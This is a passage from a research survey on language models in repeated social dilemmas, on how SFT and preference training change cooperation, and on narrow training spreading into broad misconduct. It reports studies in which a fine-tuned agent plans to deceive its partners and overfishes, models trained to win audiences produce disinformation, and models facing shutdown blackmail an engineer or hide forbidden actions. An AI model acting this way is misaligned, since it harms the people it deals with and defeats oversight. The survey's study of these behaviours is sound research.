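Cooperation could be an equilibrium in both ALIGN and CoopEval, but the incentive was much stronger in ALIGN. A donor who refused to help in ALIGN saved 1 point and risked losing 5 at its next meeting, or 4.95 after allowing for δ. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator also gave up 1 point, but the co-player gained only 2, so a defector risked losing 1.6 after allowing for δ. If punishment lasts one round, cooperating is worthwhile in ALIGN as long as about a fifth of future partners act on the record, while in CoopEval more than three-fifths must do so. An agent unsure whether others consider reputation therefore has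 good reason to help in ALIGN and to defect in CoopEval.

The payoffs cannot fully explain the results. In ALIGN, o4-mini still helped 97% of the time when δ was 0.5, which cuts the value at risk to 2.5 points. In CoopEval, models that kept the same co-player reached 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs and δ as under reputation.

*The form of the record* probably matters too. An ALIGN message contains a verdict, and sometimes advice, such as a warning to withhold help from a particular agent. CoopEval's record lists moves and points, which each reader has to judge. The simpler version doesn't show whether a defection was exploitation or justified punishment of a known defector. The fuller version contains that information, but in nested lists that the reader has to untangle. ALIGN's experiment with 0 and 1 supports this explanation, since o4-mini cooperated five times as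 often when everyone knew what the marks meant. CoopEval gave its agents no shared rule for judging conduct.

ALIGN's agents were also easier to predict than CoopEval's. Each ALIGN group consisted of copies of one model, run at a setting that made its answers nearly deterministic. In CoopEval, six different models played each other, and each submitted probabilities from which the program drew a move. An agent that chose to cooperate with 90% probability would therefore defect in about one round out of ten. GPT-4o sometimes randomised to stay unpredictable, even after working out which move was best. The record showed these defections without explaining them, and the other models rarely cooperated with an agent that had just defected.

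The prompts differed less than these results might suggest. Both told agents that future partners would learn about their moves and might respond. ALIGN's prompt also called the agent far-sighted and, in the main experiments, explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without that explanation, DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini still helped every time, while Kimi's cooperation fell from 73% to 46% and Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%. Zhu and colleagues kept the word "far-sighted" throughout, so its effect is unknown, but it could be considerable for reasoning models, judging by the long-horizon framing in *SODE*.

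The kind of game also contributed to the difference between ALIGN's and CoopEval's results. When both of ALIGN's agents chose at the same time, as in a prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini still cooperated at least 95% of the time with gossip. Llama cooperated only 17% of the time and Gemini 23%, so an average over strong and weak models would have been closer to CoopEval's.

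The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters. One test would keep CoopEval's six models and its prisoner's dilemma, but replace the list of moves with messages from earlier partners. A second would keep the list and raise the benefit of cooperation from 2 points to 5. If the messages alone restored cooperation, marketplaces for AI agents would do better to publish reviews than transaction logs. If only the higher benefit restored it, neither kind of record would be enough where the gains from cooperating are small, and agents would need contracts or mediators instead.

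## How instruction tuning and human feedback change repeated play

Nearly all the language models in the experiments so far had gone through post-training. Their play may therefore reflect their developers' choices as much as the human writing they first learned from. Comparing the same model before and after post-training helps separate the two influences.

### What human feedback rewards

In RLHF, the model of human preferences, called the reward model, gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. Training then adjusts the language model's policy *π* to maximise

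E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] is the average score of the model's answers and *π*₀ is the starting model, usually the product of SFT. KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) measures how far the model has drifted from *π*₀. It is the average of log(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*)) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. The penalty, with strength *β*, discourages strange answers that happen to score well.

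Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (March 2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

*π*\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*).

Suppose the starting model forgives a co-player's defection in half of its answers, and the reward model scores forgiving 1 point higher than retaliating. With *β* = 1, training multiplies the odds of forgiving by *e* (about 2.7), so the model forgives 73% of the time. With *β* = 0.5, it forgives 88% of the time.

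The score depends on one prompt and one answer. The prompt may include a long record of past rounds, but the objective has no term for how the co-player reacts to the answer or what either player earns later. By contrast, even a naive learner in a repeated game includes its own later rewards in its objective.

Changes that someone rating answers one at a time would hardly notice can have large effects over many rounds. Suppose two copies of a model cooperate, with a 2% chance each round that cooperation breaks down and, once it has, a 10% chance each round that it resumes. In the long run they cooperate in 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02) of all rounds, or 83%. If training changes these chances to 4% and 5%, the copies cooperate in only 56% of rounds.

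SFT has the same limitation, since the example answers don't show what they would lead to in a game. We can't infer from this limitation how the training changes play, so researchers have to test the models in games before and after it.

### Seven model families before and after training

*Coopshift* (Liu et al., October 2026) compared three versions of each of seven open-weight models: the base model, the model after SFT, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Only some of this further training was RLHF as described above. Four families used direct preference optimization, which learns from people's choices between answers without a separate reward model, and DeepSeekMath used reinforcement learning on mathematics.

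Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 or the last 40. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and asked for the highest long-run score, and the models wrote a short rationale before each move. The researchers ran every version five times at each of 84 payoff settings, across seven games:

- a public goods game;
- a common-resource game, in which each player takes a little or a lot, and every unit is worth less the more the group takes;
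- a three-player donation game;
- the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost;
- an assurance game, in which joining a project pays more than a safe alternative, but only if enough others join;
- a trust game with one investor and two trustees;
- the traveler's dilemma.

The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when the models could see 40 rounds instead of 2. It averages the six games with two options and leaves out the traveler's dilemma, in which players choose from many possible claims.

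| Family | Base model | After SFT | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2-7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

On average, the memory curse was almost absent in the base models but clear after post-training. InternLM2 was the exception, since its largest decline was in the base model.

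Most of the change came with SFT, which trains models to imitate example answers and added 6.9 points to the average decline. Preference or reward training added another 2.8 points, but with only seven model families, this increase could be due to chance, and in OLMo this training made the decline smaller. Human feedback is therefore not the main cause of the stronger memory curse in these models.

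Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training may shift the balance between withdrawing after a defection and resuming cooperation, as in the calculation above, but the study did not test this directly.

The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The original memory-curse experiments found the effect in post-trained models with up to 120 billion parameters but did not test base models, so it is unknown whether SFT has the same role at that size.

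### Are base models more cooperative?

With 40 visible rounds, the base models also cooperated more on average than the later versions in all six two-option games. One possible explanation is that models learn cooperation from human writing and lose it in post-training. The next table gives results for checking this explanation in the five games where all players have the same role. The "fall" columns show how many points cooperation dropped between the payoffs most and least favourable to it, as estimated by a straight line fitted to four settings.

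| Game | Base, % | SFT, % | Further training, % | Base, fall | SFT, fall | Further training, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58 | 38 | 37 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Common resource | 65 | 31 | 23 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Donation | 54 | 14 | 10 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76 | 47 | 40 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Assurance | 87 | 76 | 78 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |

Outside the volunteer's dilemma, the base models' average cooperation barely responded to the payoffs. In the public goods and donation games, the average was near one half, which could mean that the models were indifferent or choosing at random. This may be true of InternLM2's and Zephyr's base models, which contributed about 37% and 48% of the time in the public goods game, whatever the payoffs. But of the other five, three contributed more than 98% of the time at every payoff setting, and two contributed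 about 20% of the time or less.

A model that always gives the same answer can look cooperative. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action at least about 99% of the time in all five games in the table. But in the traveler's dilemma, where cooperating means making a high claim, its claims averaged only about 4 on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100. A preference for certain labels or positions in the list of options could explain both results.

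A model that gives nearly the same answer whatever the record contains can't show a memory curse. Some of the apparent amplification may therefore reflect SFT teaching the models to use the prompt's contents, including payoffs and past defections. In the traveler's dilemma, post-training made the models' claims more cooperative overall. The average claim rose from 40 in the base models to 67 after SFT, then fell to 62 after further training.

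Not all base models ignored the payoffs, though. The volunteering rate of OLMo's base model fell from 83% to 30% when volunteers had to give up more of their payoff.

Better use of the prompt also doesn't explain why the trained models cooperated so little. In the donation game, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least the cost of helping divided by the total benefit to the other two players. This threshold is 0.91 at the least favourable payoffs, well below the stated δ of 0.99, yet models helped only 14% of the time after SFT. Their low cooperation rates lost them points in the donation and public goods games, where every contribution raises the group's total. In the volunteer's dilemma, a lower cooperation rate can be an improvement, because one volunteer is enough and any others lose points without adding any benefit.

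### Single decisions do not predict long games

Developers often test models on separate questions. To see whether such tests predict how models behave in repeated play, Liu and colleagues also gave the models single decisions, with no past or future rounds. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the versions with preference or reward training cooperated than those with SFT alone.

| Game | Single decision | 200 rounds, 40 visible |
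|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma (size of claim) | +2.5 | −5.5 |

In four of the seven games, further training appeared to make models more cooperative in single decisions but less cooperative in repeated play. But model families differed a great deal, and the volunteer's dilemma was the only game in which the comparison between single decisions and repeated play shifted in the same direction for all seven families. A developer who relied on single decisions could conclude that preference training had helped, and then deploy a model that cooperates less with its own copies in repeated play.

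Another test varied only what the models were told about the future. Each model read a scripted record and made one choice in round 41, after being told either that this round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. The likelihood of another round made players take less from the common resource. The share choosing restraint rose by 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 after further training. In the traveler's dilemma, it lowered claims by 8, 11 and 18 points. Training strengthened the response to the future in both games, but the response favoured cooperation only in the common-resource game.

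### Predicting what people do next

Shapira and colleagues compared how well base and post-trained models predict people, using 10,050 human decisions. They tested 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, so the results can also show what post-training changes. People had bargained over money, negotiated prices, decided whether to believe a seller, or played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. The participants played against language models or against moves taken from one, though they did not know this for certain.

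The researchers gave each model the rules and the history up to a person's decision. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each option and correlated these probabilities with the choices people made. They excluded model pairs that predicted poorly or assigned too little probability to the available options. The base model predicted better in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

The result depended on whether a history had built up. The table shows how many comparisons each kind of model won.

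| Game | Round 1: base | Round 1: post-trained | Later rounds: base | Later rounds: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

The post-trained models' lead in round 1 was narrow except in bargaining. They also won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, so post-training had not simply damaged their ability to predict. The base models still won five times as often in the repeated games when both models in a pair received the same plain text, so the prompt format does not explain their advantage there.

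Shapira and colleagues explain this with the formula for *π*\*. Training raises the probability of answers that raters approve of and lowers the probability of others, but people in long games bluff, retaliate and hold back in ways that raters might not endorse. A post-trained model therefore better describes how people should behave than how they actually behave. Most of the post-trained models had gone through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't show which stage is responsible.

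If post-training suppresses retaliation, trained models should keep cooperating, but *Coopshift* found that their cooperation fell more when they could see a long history. The explanation may still be compatible with this finding. A low correlation shows only that a model's predictions follow people's choices less closely, which can happen even if the model doesn't expect too much kindness. Predicting a person's next move is also a different task from choosing one's own, and a model could do either well without the other.

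The base models' advantage was greater among larger models. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. This makes it less likely that only small models handle history differently after post-training, although the evidence concerns the models' predictions rather than their own play.

### Differences between developers

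Outsiders can't obtain the base versions of most commercial models, so they can only compare the finished products. In April 2026, Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers. Average cooperation rates across ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games of coordination and competition. The table shows how often eight of the models cooperated after each kind of move by the co-player.

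| Model | Overall, % | After cooperation, % | After defection, % | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | Models and scripts |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | Models and scripts |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | Models and scripts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | Models and scripts |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | Models and scripts |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | Models and scripts |
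| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | Scripts only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | Scripts only |

The two extremes come from different experiments. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other as well as fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, five times per pairing and game. Nine larger models played only the programs, once each. A model that meets more defectors has more reason to defect, so the 48-fold difference partly reflects the opponents. But the difference is about 38-fold among the sixteen models, which all faced the same range of opponents. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated even after a co-player had just cooperated, so its low rate was not a response to hostile partners.

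A model's developer gives at best a rough idea of how often the model will cooperate, though Affonso calls it the strongest predictor. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, but its two Haiku entries did so only about 40% of the time. Other developers' models varied even more, from 1.5% to 53.7% at OpenAI and from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google. Three of the seven developers had only one model in the study, so their models' consistency can't be judged.

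Cooperation also changed between model generations. It fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). A company that upgraded its purchasing agent from one Mini model to the next could find that it negotiates very differently under the same instructions.

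Affonso attributes these differences mainly to each developer's post-training, which is plausible given the changes within model families in *Coopshift*. But developers also use different training texts and model sizes, and without the base models, Affonso's study can't separate the effects of those choices from the effects of post-training.

### The dispute over reasoning models

Two studies from 2025 concluded that reasoning models are less cooperative than other models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each copy joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed members to reward or punish each other, then contributed up to 20 tokens. The group's total grew by 60%, and its members shared it equally. The prompt did not give the models a goal.

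Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. The other three models without reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4, o1-preview 9.2 and o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's training may explain the gap just as well as reasoning does. Longer reasoning also did not lower contributions within o3-mini, which contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run.

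*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers in single-round games, with 100 trials per game. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
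| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

They also asked GPT-4o to reason in steps, without changing its weights. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which adds a goal as well as more thought. Extended thinking made only a small difference in Claude.

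In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents almost always cooperated and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reinforces individual rationality at the group's expense.

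The competing view is that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives. The single-round results can't distinguish between the two views, because defecting earns the most points there whatever the others do. Even the ten-round game is a weak test, since models were told only that "future interactions are uncertain", not that there would be more rounds.

A better test is to change the incentives and check whether reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them. When ALIGN did this, DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini rarely helped unless doing so could benefit them. Li and Shirado report that o1 contributed more as the amount available to it grew and became more cooperative in groups with GPT-4o.

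Affonso's repeated games are harder to fit to either view. Turning on thinking lowered cooperation slightly, from 39.8% to 39.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek R1 cooperated more often than V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%, which contradicts the idea that reasoning generally makes models more selfish. But R1 also responded less than V3 to what its co-players did. It cooperated 51% of the time after a co-player cooperated and 23% after one defected, compared with 55% and 9% for V3.

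In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues study the training itself by following Nemotron-Cascade through four further stages of reinforcement learning, on following instructions, mathematics, programming and code repair. In the five games where all players have the same role, the model's cooperation rate with 40 visible rounds stayed between 52% and 54% after all four stages. But its response to payoffs grew. Between the most and least favourable payoffs, cooperation fell by 0.8 points after training on instructions, 6.8 after mathematics and about 12.7 after each of the last two stages. These estimates vary by several points between runs, but they fit the view that such training increases sensitivity to incentives.

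Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated cooperation in DeepSeekMath, although training on mathematics left it intact in another model. DeepSeekMath contributed about 36% of the time in the public goods game after SFT and only 4% after reinforcement learning. It hardly responded to the payoffs at either stage.

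## When narrow training changes how a model treats others in general

Training on a single task or kind of text can change how a model acts elsewhere. For example, Mistral learned forward-looking reasoning from one game and then cooperated in three others. Greedy play learned in a bargaining game might or might not carry over to other settings. A lesson has become a general attitude if it changes how a model treats parties or handles tasks that were not in its training.

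Three kinds of change could carry a lesson that far:

- *A changed belief about others.* The model expects people to exploit it, so it protects itself. Its conduct should then depend on whom it faces and what it knows about them.
- *A changed self-image.* The model now writes as a different character, such as a schemer instead of a helpful assistant. It should then mistreat others even when their intentions make no difference to the outcome.
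- *A learned habit.* Training made certain responses more likely, and they appear wherever a situation resembles the training. Conduct in very different situations should change little.

### Four descriptions of the same users

In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson tried to change only what a model believes about others. They compiled 1,625 realistic uses of AI assistants from OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage reports. A language model then wrote news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents about these uses, each in four versions. The versions shared the task, the user's role and the setting, but gave AI users different motives.

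| Version | Main motive of AI users | Why researchers use AI for literature reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Helping others | To make findings accessible to the public |
| Self-advancing | Pursuing legitimate personal goals | To build expertise and advance their careers |
| Task-instrumental | Completing the task | To identify the main themes |
| Antisocial | Exploiting others | To leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders |

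The researchers fine-tuned each copy of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 documents of a single version, with three training runs per version. The models played no games and received no rewards during this training.

The antisocial documents raised the model's agreement with their claims about users from 7% to 98%. On a five-point scale, its stated trust in AI users fell from 3.7 to 1.0. Its trust in people generally fell from 4.0 to 1.7, although the documents were about AI users.

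The antisocial training led the model to attribute bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other three versions. It also made the model ignore a user's history. The researchers tested this by adding five earlier requests from the same user to requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. An exploitative history raised suspicion by 26 to 29 percentage points compared with a helpful one in the other three versions, but made no difference in the antisocial version.

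### Sending money to a person or a device

In the trust game, each model had $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it. The table shows how many dollars the models sent after reading a record of ten earlier exchanges with other participants. In the "random device" rows, a device set the amount returned, and the other participant kept the rest.

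| Who decides the return | Past returns | Original model | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| AI-assistant user | Generous | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device | Generous | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person | Exploitative | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device | Exploitative | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The antisocial model sent an average of $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 to a device with the same record. Before training, the model had treated the two almost alike. After training, it also sent AI users half as much as other people with equally generous records. Both differences fit a changed belief about others, because the model sent less to the kind of recipient that the documents described.

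The $0.08 is the sensible figure of the two. A record of small returns predicts a loss whether a person or a device decides, so a model that only maximized its earnings would have sent nothing to the device either.

Other transfers fit the belief explanation less well. With no record of past exchanges, the antisocial model sent an unfamiliar person $3.47 and the original model sent $1.54, even though the antisocial model stated lower trust. The prosocial model sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten, although the longer record was stronger evidence against the other player.

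Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Without a record, OLMo sent a person $2.30 before training, $3.40 after the prosocial documents and $1.10 after the antisocial ones, so here the antisocial documents did lower transfers. Yet if it sent the full $10, the antisocial OLMo predicted it would get $13.20 back, slightly more than the $12.60 the prosocial one predicted. The antisocial OLMo sent $3.50 to an exploitative device and $1.50 to an exploitative person, but the prosocial OLMo sent the device $6.50. In Qwen, the antisocial model sent the device more than the prosocial one did.

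### One antisocial agent at a shared lake

The researchers then placed the models in a fishing simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and each aims to maximise its own long-term income. Every month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely.

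| Group | Qwen: runs reaching month 12 | Qwen: average months survived | OLMo: runs reaching month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 7 of 15 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 0 of 15 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 0 of 15 |

In the first month, a single antisocial Qwen agent took 23.3 tons on average, while each of the others took 10. That leaves 36.7 tons, which grow to 73.4, so the sustainable catch falls to about 7.3 tons per agent.

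In every run, the antisocial Qwen agent privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. After promising a limit, it caught more than that limit in 82% of the months. One agent agreed to take 10 tons but planned to take 12, because it could pass off the difference as a "minor oversight". It apologised when another agent objected, then planned the same catch and excuse for the next month, and the lake collapsed in month 4.

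Distrust alone does not explain this behavior. An agent that expects others to empty the lake has a reason to fish quickly, but this one could see that its partners were taking 10 tons. The strategy also did not serve the model's stated goal, since its actual and planned catches in that run add up to 69 tons, and it would have caught 120 by taking 10 tons a month for a year. The model may have begun to act like the users it had read about, which would be a change in its self-image.

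Groups of five prosocial agents did worse than groups of five original ones in both model families, so some of the damage probably came from the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning made the models worse at following the simulation's format. For Qwen, the researchers had to add a short round of reinforcement learning on tool use to reduce the errors. But this damage cannot explain the difference between one prosocial and one antisocial agent in the same group, because both went through the same training procedure.

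### How little text changed the belief

Real training data would contain far fewer descriptions of malicious users, so Kumar and colleagues also mixed the antisocial documents into ordinary web text. When these documents made up 1% of the text, the model endorsed the antisocial claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. That 1% consisted of about 130 documents, each used about three times in training.

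The 1% result is about stated beliefs, and the model's transfers did not follow them closely. In this series, the model sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 when 1% of the text was antisocial and $3.51 when all of it was. A second antisocial corpus, which avoided describing how AI assistants behave, produced the same 64% endorsement at 1% but transfers of $5.41.

### Rewards for winning over an audience

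A model can also learn to act dishonestly without reading about dishonest people, if dishonesty helps it win. In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compete for customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign statements for the same candidate or two posts about the same news article. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose the message they preferred.

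The basic method trained the model to imitate whichever message won the most votes. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of the messages. Neither method rewarded accuracy, though the prompts told the model to stay truthful.

GPT-4o checked each message for misconduct by comparing it with the product description, biography or article behind it. El and Zou reviewed 100 of these assessments by hand and mostly agreed with them, although GPT-4o missed some messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour. The table shows how often models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions, and what share of their messages GPT-4o flagged.

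| Task and misconduct | Model | Win rate, % | Flagged before, % | Flagged after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the toll in the article was at least 78.

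El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The changes in the sales task were much smaller in absolute terms. Qwen's increase there amounts to about four more misleading pitches across 1,024 products. The paper's headline figures also combine different training runs. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained with the basic method, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing paired with it comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

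Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so winning did not always require deception. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by attributes such as age and income instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

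The gains from training carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou tested for misconduct only on the tasks the models had trained on, using new products, candidates and articles. Their results are therefore consistent with a habit learned for those tasks, and don't show that a model trained to sell would also deceive a negotiating partner.

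### When the lesson spreads to unrelated tasks

In *emergent misalignment*, narrow training leads a model to behave harmfully in unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after models they fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned. Other researchers found that year that training on harmless examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, also produced broad misalignment. An Anthropic study, also from 2025, reported that models can learn to reward hack just from training on documents about it.

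Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (February 2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether corrective training reverses such changes. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers to those questions or on secure code.

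At each stage, the models answered 320 prompts that invited insults, stereotypes, illegal advice and other harmful content. They also chose between harmful and harmless actions in hypothetical situations, and rated their own harmfulness. The table shows scores averaged across the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1.

| Measure | Before | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
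|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | Near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

After corrective training on correct trivia answers, the models' stated intentions were almost harmless again, but more than half of the increase in harmful answers remained. The full-size GPT-4.1 recovered most, with the harm score for its answers falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The nano version trained on code did not recover, and its score went from 0.21 to 0.23.

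The gap between the models' self-ratings and their answers may come partly from how Vaugrante and colleagues scored the answers, rather than from a habit that remained after the models' self-image recovered. For each prompt, they generated ten answers and counted only the most harmful one, but they averaged the self-ratings. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time will produce at least one in about 40% of sets of ten. Scoring every answer would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring method.

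The study also included no games or negotiations, so it does not show whether a model that has gone through corrective training treats a co-player as it did before.

### Training towards better conduct

Helpful lessons can also spread, but how well they spread depends on what the training examples contain. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from harming people in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system about to be shut down can blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average.

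| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines to do harm | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3 |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1 |

Claude took the right action in every example of declining, yet these examples had little effect even on very similar tests. The advice examples worked far better, although in them the user faced the dilemma and Claude only talked about it. The explanations seem to be the reason. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

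Training on similar dilemmas also did not reduce misconduct in a separate, broader audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This pattern is consistent with a learned habit, and it can mislead developers because the test score improves while the wider problem remains.

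Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This training reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the documents and stories resembled the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on avoiding harm.

In December 2026, however, Lindsey wrote in another Anthropic team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. The two accounts agree about training on examples of good conduct alone, but they are harder to reconcile on training with documents and stories, which are meant to shape character. Kutasov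 and colleagues measured success mainly with three kinds of dilemma and an automated audit, and they acknowledge that Claude might still act harmfully in situations these did not cover.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives further reason to doubt that narrow training has broad effects. The researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI before its reasoning training. The model became less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

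The order of training may explain why Anthropic's documents had a more lasting effect. Anthropic followed them with reinforcement learning that also rewarded harmless conduct, whereas reasoning training has a different aim. The models in *Social Priors* had finished post-training before they were trained on text about users, so it is unknown whether their distrust would persist through a full round of post-training.

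### Belief, self-image or habit?

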